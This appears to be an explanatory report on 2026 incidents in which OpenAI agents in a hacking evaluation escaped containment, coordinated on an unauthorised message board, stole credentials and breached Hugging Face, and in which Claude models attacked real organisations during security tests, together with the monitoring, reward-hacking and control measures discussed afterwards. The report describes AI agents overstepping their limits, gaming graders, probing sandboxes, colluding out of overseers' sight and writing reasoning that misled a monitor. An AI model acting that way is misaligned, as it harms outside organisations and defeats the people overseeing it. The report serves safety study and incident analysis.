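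An unsolved task is also not necessarily impossible. Wijk and colleagues report that the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. That would be between 269 and 359 tasks, well over the 198 that went unsolved. One possible explanation is that OpenAI did not check which flaw an agent had used, so models may have solved some of these tasks another way.

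### How training rewarded cheating and communication

The agents looked for another way because their tasks were impossible, but OpenAI traces their willingness to break into systems to reward hacking, which arises from the way companies train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. If the grader checks only the result, successful cheating earns the same reward as honest work.

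OpenAI gives an example from the training of the models involved. An agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with those of its own version. The agent found a weakness that let it reach the hidden copy and submitted the original as its own work. The submission matched perfectly, so the grader rewarded it, which made the model more likely to do something similar again.

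In another case, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post show a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser had unrestricted access to the machine, and used that access to change the time. This also earned a reward. The case is harder to classify as cheating because the agent did what it was told. OpenAI acknowledges that users sometimes want shortcuts, so it is difficult to train a model to find only acceptable ones.

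OpenAI reviewed records of a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that this kind of probing became more common as the run went on. Cheating also increased in the runs behind the incident, though most of it was much milder, such as looking up an answer on a public website.

The agents' habit of communicating with one another seems to have a similar origin. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool learned to communicate through whatever resources they shared, and training reinforced this too. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same during the run OpenAI examined, but more serious kinds, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

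This helps explain why an agent would ruin its own task for the benefit of others. Reward hacking alone does not explain it, because an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do so. Learning to cooperate might give it one, especially if it treated a message from another agent as an instruction. One researcher suggested this explanation to Wijk and colleagues, who did not have the chance to test it.

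OpenAI describes the incident as the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which may be true of its scale but is much less true of its parts. In May, agents doing work unrelated to ExploitGym had left one another notes, used exposed credentials and reached the internet without permission. Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had since shown a general tendency to set up unauthorised message boards. A company that trains persistent agents on very large numbers of tasks will also struggle to avoid giving them some impossible ones by mistake, as OpenAI did with the missing spreadsheet documents.

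### What the outside investigators could and could not check

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first two, they worked with about 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI, which covered only around 30% of the activity related to the attack. For the third, OpenAI provided a much fuller set of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their authors and concluded that this set covered a little over 90% of what happened on the board.

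OpenAI could remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' account. It limited them to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, so they paraphrased many others, and it withheld details of how it had trained and used the research model. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from omissions they mark. They took no payment for the work but accepted free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that wanting companies to invite outsiders again affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions.

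The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When it summarised the misleading code change at Hugging Face, it did not say plainly that the change was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have.

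This affects some findings more than others. The message count depends mostly on simple text matching, and Hugging Face's own records confirm the break-in. But the estimate of 700 attackers, the ranking of motives and the finding that the agents almost never tried to deceive people all depend on Sol's reading of the transcripts. The finding about deception needs the most caution, because an analyst that sympathised with the agents would be likely to overlook evidence of it.

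Under the terms they had agreed with OpenAI, the investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or what happened after 13 July. The public has only OpenAI's account of the causes in training and of the compromise of 19 July.

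## How OpenAI missed the warnings and what it changed

OpenAI's staff noticed parts of the agents' behaviour three times before the break-in at Hugging Face. They did not connect the company's agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers and the company could have ended the test at any point, so supervision failed as well as containment.

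### What staff noticed and how they responded

OpenAI described the following signals and responses in its August report. The last column shows whether staff lacked information, did not understand it, or lacked the authority to stop the agents.

| When | Signal | Response | What was lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | None that OpenAI reported | Understanding, because the team already had the information |
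| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop | Understanding |
| 5 July | After Artifactory failed, responders found an unauthorised administrator in it | They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about | Information about the message board, which had not reached the leaders in charge |
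| 7 July | OpenAI already knew about the compromise | It restarted the security tests | Understanding of what the agents would try next |
| 8–18 July | No alert that OpenAI reported, but Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July | On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data | Information |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual requests linked to Artifactory's access rights | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later | Probably information about how far the agents had got |

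The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend. The security tool had detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find open ones. Responders worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems, so they had most of the important facts two weeks before the break-in. Agents had made themselves administrators on the evening of 26 June, and on 29 June they began running their own code inside Artifactory. Stopping the run might have kept them from running that code, although other tests used Artifactory too.

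OpenAI doesn't explain the advice to let the run continue. One possible reason is that a port sweep looks like normal work in a hacking test. The responders would have needed to ask whether the agents were attacking their assigned target or the network around it.

Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt copy of Artifactory running less than six hours later. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's developer. They handled the software flaw quickly and competently, but this did not change what the agents were trying to do. The leaders responsible for incident response either did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered, although responders had found it eight days earlier. On 6 July, the new copy rejected three attempts to reach outside websites. The security tests resumed the next day, and agents were back on the internet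 by 00:06 on 8 July.

The alert of 19 July came at 12:03. By 14:43, agents had read the 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. Just before 16:00, they took control of a host machine. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems therefore came after the alert.

There is little evidence that anyone lacked the authority to act. On 27 June, responders advised against stopping the run. They took Artifactory offline on 5 July and ended the tests on 19 July. But OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause or end an agent's work, which suggests that the rules had been unclear.

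OpenAI also lacked a reliable list of what was running. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the research model's family had been shut down. On 29 July they found another version still in use.

The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. There were other signs of trouble that summer. In June, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, and the authorities learned of it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026).

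### Why the safeguards were off

OpenAI ran ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Classifiers in its products block dangerous hacking requests. If those classifiers had been on during the test, a low score could have meant either that the model lacked the skill or that a classifier had stopped it. OpenAI uses such scores to decide how strong a model's safeguards need to be before release, so it needs to know what the model can do without those safeguards.

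This is a good reason to turn off the classifiers, but it does not explain the lack of monitoring. A monitor can read an agent's work and alert a person without changing the score. OpenAI says it had monitored models' reasoning for some time, but mainly when employees used coding agents, and much less in research. The July tests therefore depended on the sandbox and conventional network alarms.

OpenAI was supervising some of its other agents more closely. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes how OpenAI paused employees' access to a model trained for long tasks after the model took unwanted actions. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows a whole session.

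### How chain-of-thought monitoring works

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, another model usually reads that reasoning for signs of harmful intent.

In the payroll example, where an agent uses a colleague's password to speed up a sales report, the server's records would show only the colleague logging in. But if the agent had first reasoned that nobody gave it the password and that using it would be quicker, a monitor could detect that the agent had identified its lack of permission. The monitor would flag the session, and software or a person would decide whether to stop it.

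A monitor can also read the agent's actions and compare them with earlier steps. Creating one folder in a software store may look harmless, but an agent that creates hundreds of folders with questions in their names is using the store to communicate. OpenAI built its monitor for long sessions to read the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the session continue if the alarm was false.

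By October 2026, OpenAI monitored its internal use of models in several stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (small programs that look for patterns in a model's internal calculations), a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and a human response. This takes a lot of computing power, and the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives the figure.

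The July agents were an easy case for this kind of monitoring because they wrote openly about their plans to fool the scoring. Other models may be less open. The Next Web reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged in August that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. Training can make this worse, because a model that developers penalise whenever it writes about cheating may learn to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

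OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, found the model better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This weakens the case for relying on written reasoning as the main safeguard. A stated plan to break a rule is still strong evidence, but the absence of one is weaker evidence that an agent is safe. For that reason, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that frontier AI development should continue only if developers can confidently say they would detect such reasoning.

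Companies therefore also need alarms that do not depend on what a model writes. Such alarms raised the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July after detecting unusual network traffic, a failed service and strange requests for access. All three alarms worked, but further harm followed two of them because of how people responded, and the third came too late to protect Hugging Face.

### Whether the missing safeguards would have prevented the attack

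After the attack, OpenAI tested several safeguards that the July agents had run without. OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents were on the internet three days before the breach and their reasoning was easy to understand.

But an alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. Responders took five and a half hours on 19 July, and even that would have been fast enough with a day's warning. A response like the one on 27 June would not have helped, because nobody stopped that run.

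The monitor's designers also knew what the agents had done, and a recorded attack is easier to recognise than one nobody has seen before. OpenAI did not say in the August report how often the monitor raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 30,000 agents that were working honestly, staff would have 300 false alarms to check and could easily dismiss a real alarm.

OpenAI also replayed some of the agents' recorded sessions through automatic review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run. In these preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session. OpenAI did not say how many sessions it tested.

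How much that would have helped depends on what happens after the reviewer flags an action. Suppose the reviewer has an independent 90% chance of catching each dangerous action.

- **If a flag only blocks that action**, the agent can try again. Over 20 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88%.
- **If one flag ends the session**, the agent has to get every dangerous action past the reviewer. The chance of doing that three times in a row is 0.1³ = 0.001, or 0.1%.

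Real attempts are not independent, because a reviewer that misses one action may miss similar ones for the same reason. The July agents also shared what they learned, so a trick that worked for one could have spread to hundreds. A reviewer that catches most dangerous actions is therefore much more useful for triggering an agent's shutdown than for filtering its actions.

The largest effect OpenAI claimed came from product settings. The company built a new test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. It then ran the model with the scaffolding and standing instructions from its products, which tell the model to stay within bounds. OpenAI says only that this "can" reduce the tendency to attack by a factor of more than 100, and it did not publish the original rate. It attributes the result to ChatGPT's settings in one passage and to those of Codex, its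 coding agent, in another.

About 700 agents joined the July attack, so a hundredfold reduction could still leave about seven. That could have been enough, since one agent found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and one was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. But the agents also encouraged and helped one another. With far fewer willing to cheat, the message board might never have attracted the crowd that made the attack possible. A test of single agents can't measure either effect, and OpenAI did not say whether its new test included a message board.

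The result suggests that the models' behaviour depends heavily on their instructions. OpenAI can use this in its own products, but developers who build agents on its models often write their own instructions and may leave out the ones that helped.

OpenAI also says it found that the classifiers in its products would have flagged what the models wrote during ExploitGym as unsafe. This is little evidence about what happened in July, because ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks. A classifier that blocks dangerous hacking should flag honest attempts at those tasks too, so using one would have stopped the test along with the attack.

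Replaying a recorded attack can show whether a safeguard recognises it, and missing the July sessions would have been a serious failure for OpenAI's monitor. But recorded agents can't react to the safeguard. Live agents would have tried something else when they met a blocked command or a new warning, as they did after OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory. New runs, like those with the product settings, let agents react, but only to the situation the test designers have built. Neither kind of test can show what the staff on duty would have decided.

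### Pauses, time limits and a way to stop agents

OpenAI first slowed its work on 18 August. It had paused reinforcement learning for its newest planned model for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's highest category of hacking ability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

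A week later, OpenAI published time limits for responding to its monitors. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the agents.

The last rule would have made the most difference on 27 June. The on-call staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed evidence that the alarm was false to let it continue, but their investigation had found that the alarm was real.

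On 20 September, soon after OpenAI introduced the new arrangements, an agent in training got around its network restrictions while working on a research question. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to send questions to a chatbot outside OpenAI. According to TechSpot, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the agent kept running for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

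*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes a delay about two hours longer than the August rule seems to allow. Detection had still improved a great deal since July, when agents had been on the internet for more than 11 days before OpenAI began stopping the tests. The failure now came at a later stage, when people knew about the problem but the automatic stop did not work.

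OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It decided not to resume training the model that had got out, and planned a new training run with further work on alignment.

OpenAI also built a central system for stopping agents, called Control Room. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system connects to every research job that runs a model and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the models' output stops too, so a fault cannot leave the agents running unsupervised. The system also addresses the problem of 29 July, when staff found a version of the model that they had missed.

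*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese summary of OpenAI's new safety measures, gives more detail on Control Room. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. Stopping the model can take up to 35 seconds because those computers store a recent permission to run and do not continuously check for a new one. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

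The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop the agent. At the pace of the July attack, almost three actions a minute, agents would take one or two actions in 35 seconds, about 50 in the 18 minutes before a person acknowledged the September alert, and more than 400 in the two and a half hours that followed. Control Room should eliminate most of the two-and-a-half-hour delay, but the 18-minute delay still depends on OpenAI's monitors and staff.

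Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has set up elsewhere. In July, an agent installed a small program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. If OpenAI had stopped all its models, the program would have received no new commands, but Hugging Face would still have had to find and remove it and the stolen credentials.

### Cutting off the internet during training

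Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that in October OpenAI moved its most advanced models offline during training. Three layers now separate these models from the internet. A sandbox limits what an agent may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer underneath, and a network boundary separates the whole group of computers from the outside. OpenAI has also removed Artifactory, which the agents used to get out in July, from the research environment.

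OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out of containment so that staff can find the gaps first. The findings in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* include escapes from strengthened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The agents did much the same things in July. The results are a good reason to test, and also not to rely on containment alone, because no test can show that the models have found every gap.

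Removing internet access may also create more of the impossible tasks that led agents to the message board, because agents can't honestly complete tasks that need the internet. OpenAI will have to supply stored copies of the online material or remove those tasks from training.

Once employees begin using a model for their daily work, it is no longer isolated and can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers this a large change in risk and relies more on the model's alignment, classifiers and monitoring. OpenAI monitors all internal use of models with tools and generally requires employees who use Codex to turn on automatic review. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employees, and another before it is released to the public.

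### Safety cases and outside assessors

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have long required similar documents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had combined the company's measures into one policy covering a model from training to public release. If the evidence falls short of OpenAI's standard, the company may stop training or withhold a model.

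A safety case could have raised useful questions before the restart on 7 July. Its writers would have had to explain why the agents had taken over Artifactory and why they would not do it again. But it would have been only as good as their information, and the leaders in charge did not know about the message board.

OpenAI now lets any employee propose an incident for public disclosure. If people disagree about whether to publish it, an internal group of safety leaders decides. This might give a team like the one that noticed the message board in May another way to draw attention to what it found, although disclosing an incident does not by itself stop it.

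Before the attack, outside organisations usually tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Nearly all the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so it would never have had a pre-release test.

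OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November. Apollo Research set out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce set out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes terms for the others in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
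|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it. Six people will work there for four months | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. A separate test of the monitors has preliminary agreement | The first phase covers only that run |
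| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, over six weeks from early December | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The restriction on Transluce is especially awkward because it would have prevented Transluce from publishing results about the research model behind most of the July attack. Transluce could still have described the problem to people with some power over OpenAI, because its full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. OpenAI can request redactions, but Transluce can say publicly if the redactions significantly affected its conclusions.

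Altman had pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of that pledge. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It must ask OpenAI for anything beyond the agreed material, but it plans to publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

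METR's planned test of the monitors is the most relevant to OpenAI's claim about July, that an alert would have come more than a day before the breach. OpenAI has already worked with METR on one stress test of its monitoring, but this claim still comes only from OpenAI.

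## Three intrusions by Claude models during security tests

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own security tests for similar behaviour. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and found that Claude had entered a real organisation's systems in six of them. Claude attacked the same company in four of the six runs, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

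The earliest intrusion happened in April. Anthropic began notifying the three organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of them by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### A false statement in the instructions

All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests built by Irregular, a security company that works with AI developers. In each test, Claude received a fictional scenario and had to break into a target machine to retrieve a flag. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had turned off its hacking classifiers for the tests, but the models kept their ordinary safety training.

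The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, and they did not say which systems were in scope. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the test machines were in fact online. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude therefore did not need to break out of a sandbox.

Designers of such tests often add realistic details, so a convincing company website is weak evidence that the company exists. A model that trusted its instructions could reasonably mistake the first real website it found for part of the exercise. But the runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and much stronger evidence emerged during that time.

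A model's written reasoning can misrepresent why it acted, so Anthropic replayed parts of the runs for a second investigation, published on 9 September. Researchers cut off the record of a run at a chosen point, changed what the model had just read, and had the model continue from there many times. If a false belief was causing an attack, correcting the belief should have stopped the attack.

### Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name

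Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions to attack the intended target, without success. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name.

Opus 4.7 wrote that the website was real and that the 433 accounts it had found belonged to real users. It still downloaded their email addresses, deleted an account and copied chat histories, and it stopped only when the site no longer responded. In the other three runs, the model also recognised that the system was real and carried on. Opus 4.7 also found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left.

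The model wrongly concluded that it had permission. When researchers paused the run and questioned it, it identified the company as real in 89% of its answers but claimed authorisation to access the system in 75%. It reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because the name matched and the test network could reach it. When researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, it conceded every time that it had none.

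The replays support this explanation. In unmodified replays, Opus 4.7 acted against the real site about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the figure to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was read-only. A direct prohibition from the test's operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 would respect a limit that someone pointed out, but it questioned its own authorisation in only 1.5% of replays.

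### How Mythos 5 argued itself back into a simulation

In a different test, Claude Mythos 5 found a document with instructions for a fictional company's employees to install a certain Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Mythos 5 decided to publish one containing hidden code that would run when the fictional employees installed it.

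To publish on PyPI, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It tried to get money for a phone number, including by looking for cryptocurrency, and failed. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and uploaded the package.

The package ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that automatically install new packages to check them for malware. One scanner exposed its credentials to the hidden code, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour.

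Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It later concluded that the internet was simulated. It did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the websites' identities, and it took the systems' 2026 date as a sign that the environment was staged. When the scanners installed its package, it treated them as a scripted part of the exercise.

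Mythos 5 could interpret this evidence correctly. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the run without the surrounding context, they judged 79% of the results to have come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly made that judgment for only about 1%. It also became less likely to acknowledge doubt as the run went on. Shortly after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of its answers to researchers' questions, but this fell close to zero by the time it published the package.

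Correcting the belief had less effect than it should have. Researchers replayed the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of them, roughly as often as before. Only a flat statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

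A reminder to stay within scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An instruction given at the start of an hours-long run may therefore be much less effective than a test designer expects.

Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew it was misleading anyone, and tools for examining its internal calculations showed only weak signs of unstated doubt. However, the model admitted possible harm about twice as often (27% versus 13%) when researchers told it that no operator would read the answer.

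Mythos 5's written reasoning also misled a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors over the record, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about cheating, whereas Mythos 5 wrote a justification, and a monitor that relies on a model's account of its situation can make the same mistake as the model.

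### The research model that stopped

The third model was an internal research model that Anthropic expects to be about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, before the model had finished. While looking for the target, the model reached the internet and ran tests to check whether the internet was real. It wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica.

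The model then scanned about 9,000 possible targets and assumed that nearby machines were there for other contestants. It broke into one company's systems, downloaded files and installed a program to control the systems remotely. Later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped without anyone telling it to.

The replays made this case much less encouraging than it was in July, when it was the most encouraging of the three. When researchers restarted the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further block of ten actions had the same, independent chance, the model would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.43). But the decisions may not be independent, because a model that has explained away one warning may explain away the next for the same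 reason.

The model's belief about whether the target was real did affect its behavior. It stopped every time researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, and it never stopped when the inserted statement said the internet was simulated. The difficulty was getting the model to reach the right conclusion on its own.

### Whether the failure was operational

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test. Closing the network connection would have prevented all three intrusions, and a clear list of permitted targets might have too. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) quotes Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security firm NyxLab, making a similar point. Gan argues that people who give an AI system a goal and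 let it choose the method should expect some methods they did not intend.

A fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, best supports this view. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. It tried to give up seven more times, but it also looked for other ways to finish, broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information. The research model likewise abandoned its task in every replay in which researchers gave it a working way to do so soon after its target had shut down.

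The false statement about the internet mainly explains why the models were confused at first. It doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real, or why Mythos 5 went ahead in replays where it admitted the target might be real. Even in July, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5's efforts to publish the package fell short of ideal behaviour regardless of what the model believed.

Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, where the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. It did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

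Anthropic changed its position in two steps. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it blamed both operational security and two alignment problems. In the September investigation, it called these problems biased reasoning and recklessness, and conceded that in July it had been too confident about Claude's beliefs, because its only evidence was the model's own statements. The later explanation is much better supported, because although the operational error gave the models access to real systems, the models themselves used that access to carry out hours of attacks.

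One of Anthropic's training decisions probably contributed. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with tasks that contained a legitimate obstacle and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic chose the version trained without those tasks because employees found it more usable. The company had worried that the tasks made the model lazy, but it no longer thinks they were a major cause of the laziness and now calls leaving them out a mistake.

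The software developer Simon Willison considered the PyPI case the most concerning of the original three. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), he called this kind of testing "a spectacularly risky business". Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally checked only a sample of records afterwards. It gave the least attention to tests run by outside partners.

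Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a task can be solved, check that the sandbox is closed and monitor each run as it happens. It also wants instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open, the first instruction still applies, but the second is false and may lead the model to misread what it finds.

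### Whether newer models behave better

Anthropic noted in July that only the newest of the three models had stopped, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. Three incidents can't establish such a trend. Each model had a different task and saw different evidence, and two of the three incidents consisted of a single run. Mythos 5 was also newer than Opus 4.7, yet its conduct worried Anthropic more.

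Anthropic has since compared eight models in two simulated tests. One was a capture-the-flag task whose only solution was out of scope, and researchers counted severely harmful actions, such as breaking into another organisation's systems. The other was a set of coding tasks that a model could not finish without probing its sandbox or breaking out of it.

| Model, older ones first | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
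|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The sandbox results mostly support the idea that newer models behave better, except for Mythos 5, but the capture-the-flag results do not. In the capture-the-flag tests, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved far better than Mythos 5 but worse than Opus 4.7, the model that had knowingly attacked a real company.

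Both columns should be read with caution because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In the capture-the-flag test, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. That is less worrying than attacking a real company, but a model that holds back only when it believes its surroundings are real will do harm when it mistakes a real system for a simulation.

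Nearly all this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published the Mythos 5 record so that others can examine it. In September, the company announced an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to records and employees. METR had published no findings from the investigation by early December. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discusses a different document and is based only on that document.

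### What a rate of one in 23,500 means

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure the chance that a Claude agent doing office work will break into someone's systems. The test models were told to hack something and ran without the usual classifiers, which probably made intrusions more likely than in ordinary use. But the total covers every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, including many in which it may never have looked for a way out.

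The count is also very small. Four of the six runs involved the same task and the same company, so they are not independent. Counting the three incidents instead of the six runs gives a rate of one in 47,000. Even if the three incidents were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000.

Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, which brought the total to seven runs in four incidents. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe. The rate depends almost entirely on which runs are counted. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but most of those records came from training and other work that had little to do with these tests. In the British exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of runs, although that figure covers a wider range of behaviour than breaking into systems.

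Even a rate of one intrusion in 23,500 runs is a concern when agents run in large numbers. A company carrying out a million comparable runs a day could expect about 43 intrusions daily. One run can also affect many organisations, as happened with the PyPI package.

Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Milder out-of-scope actions have occurred more widely. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around a token or fee that restricted access to data. Some involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The count of six in 141,006 excludes these cases.

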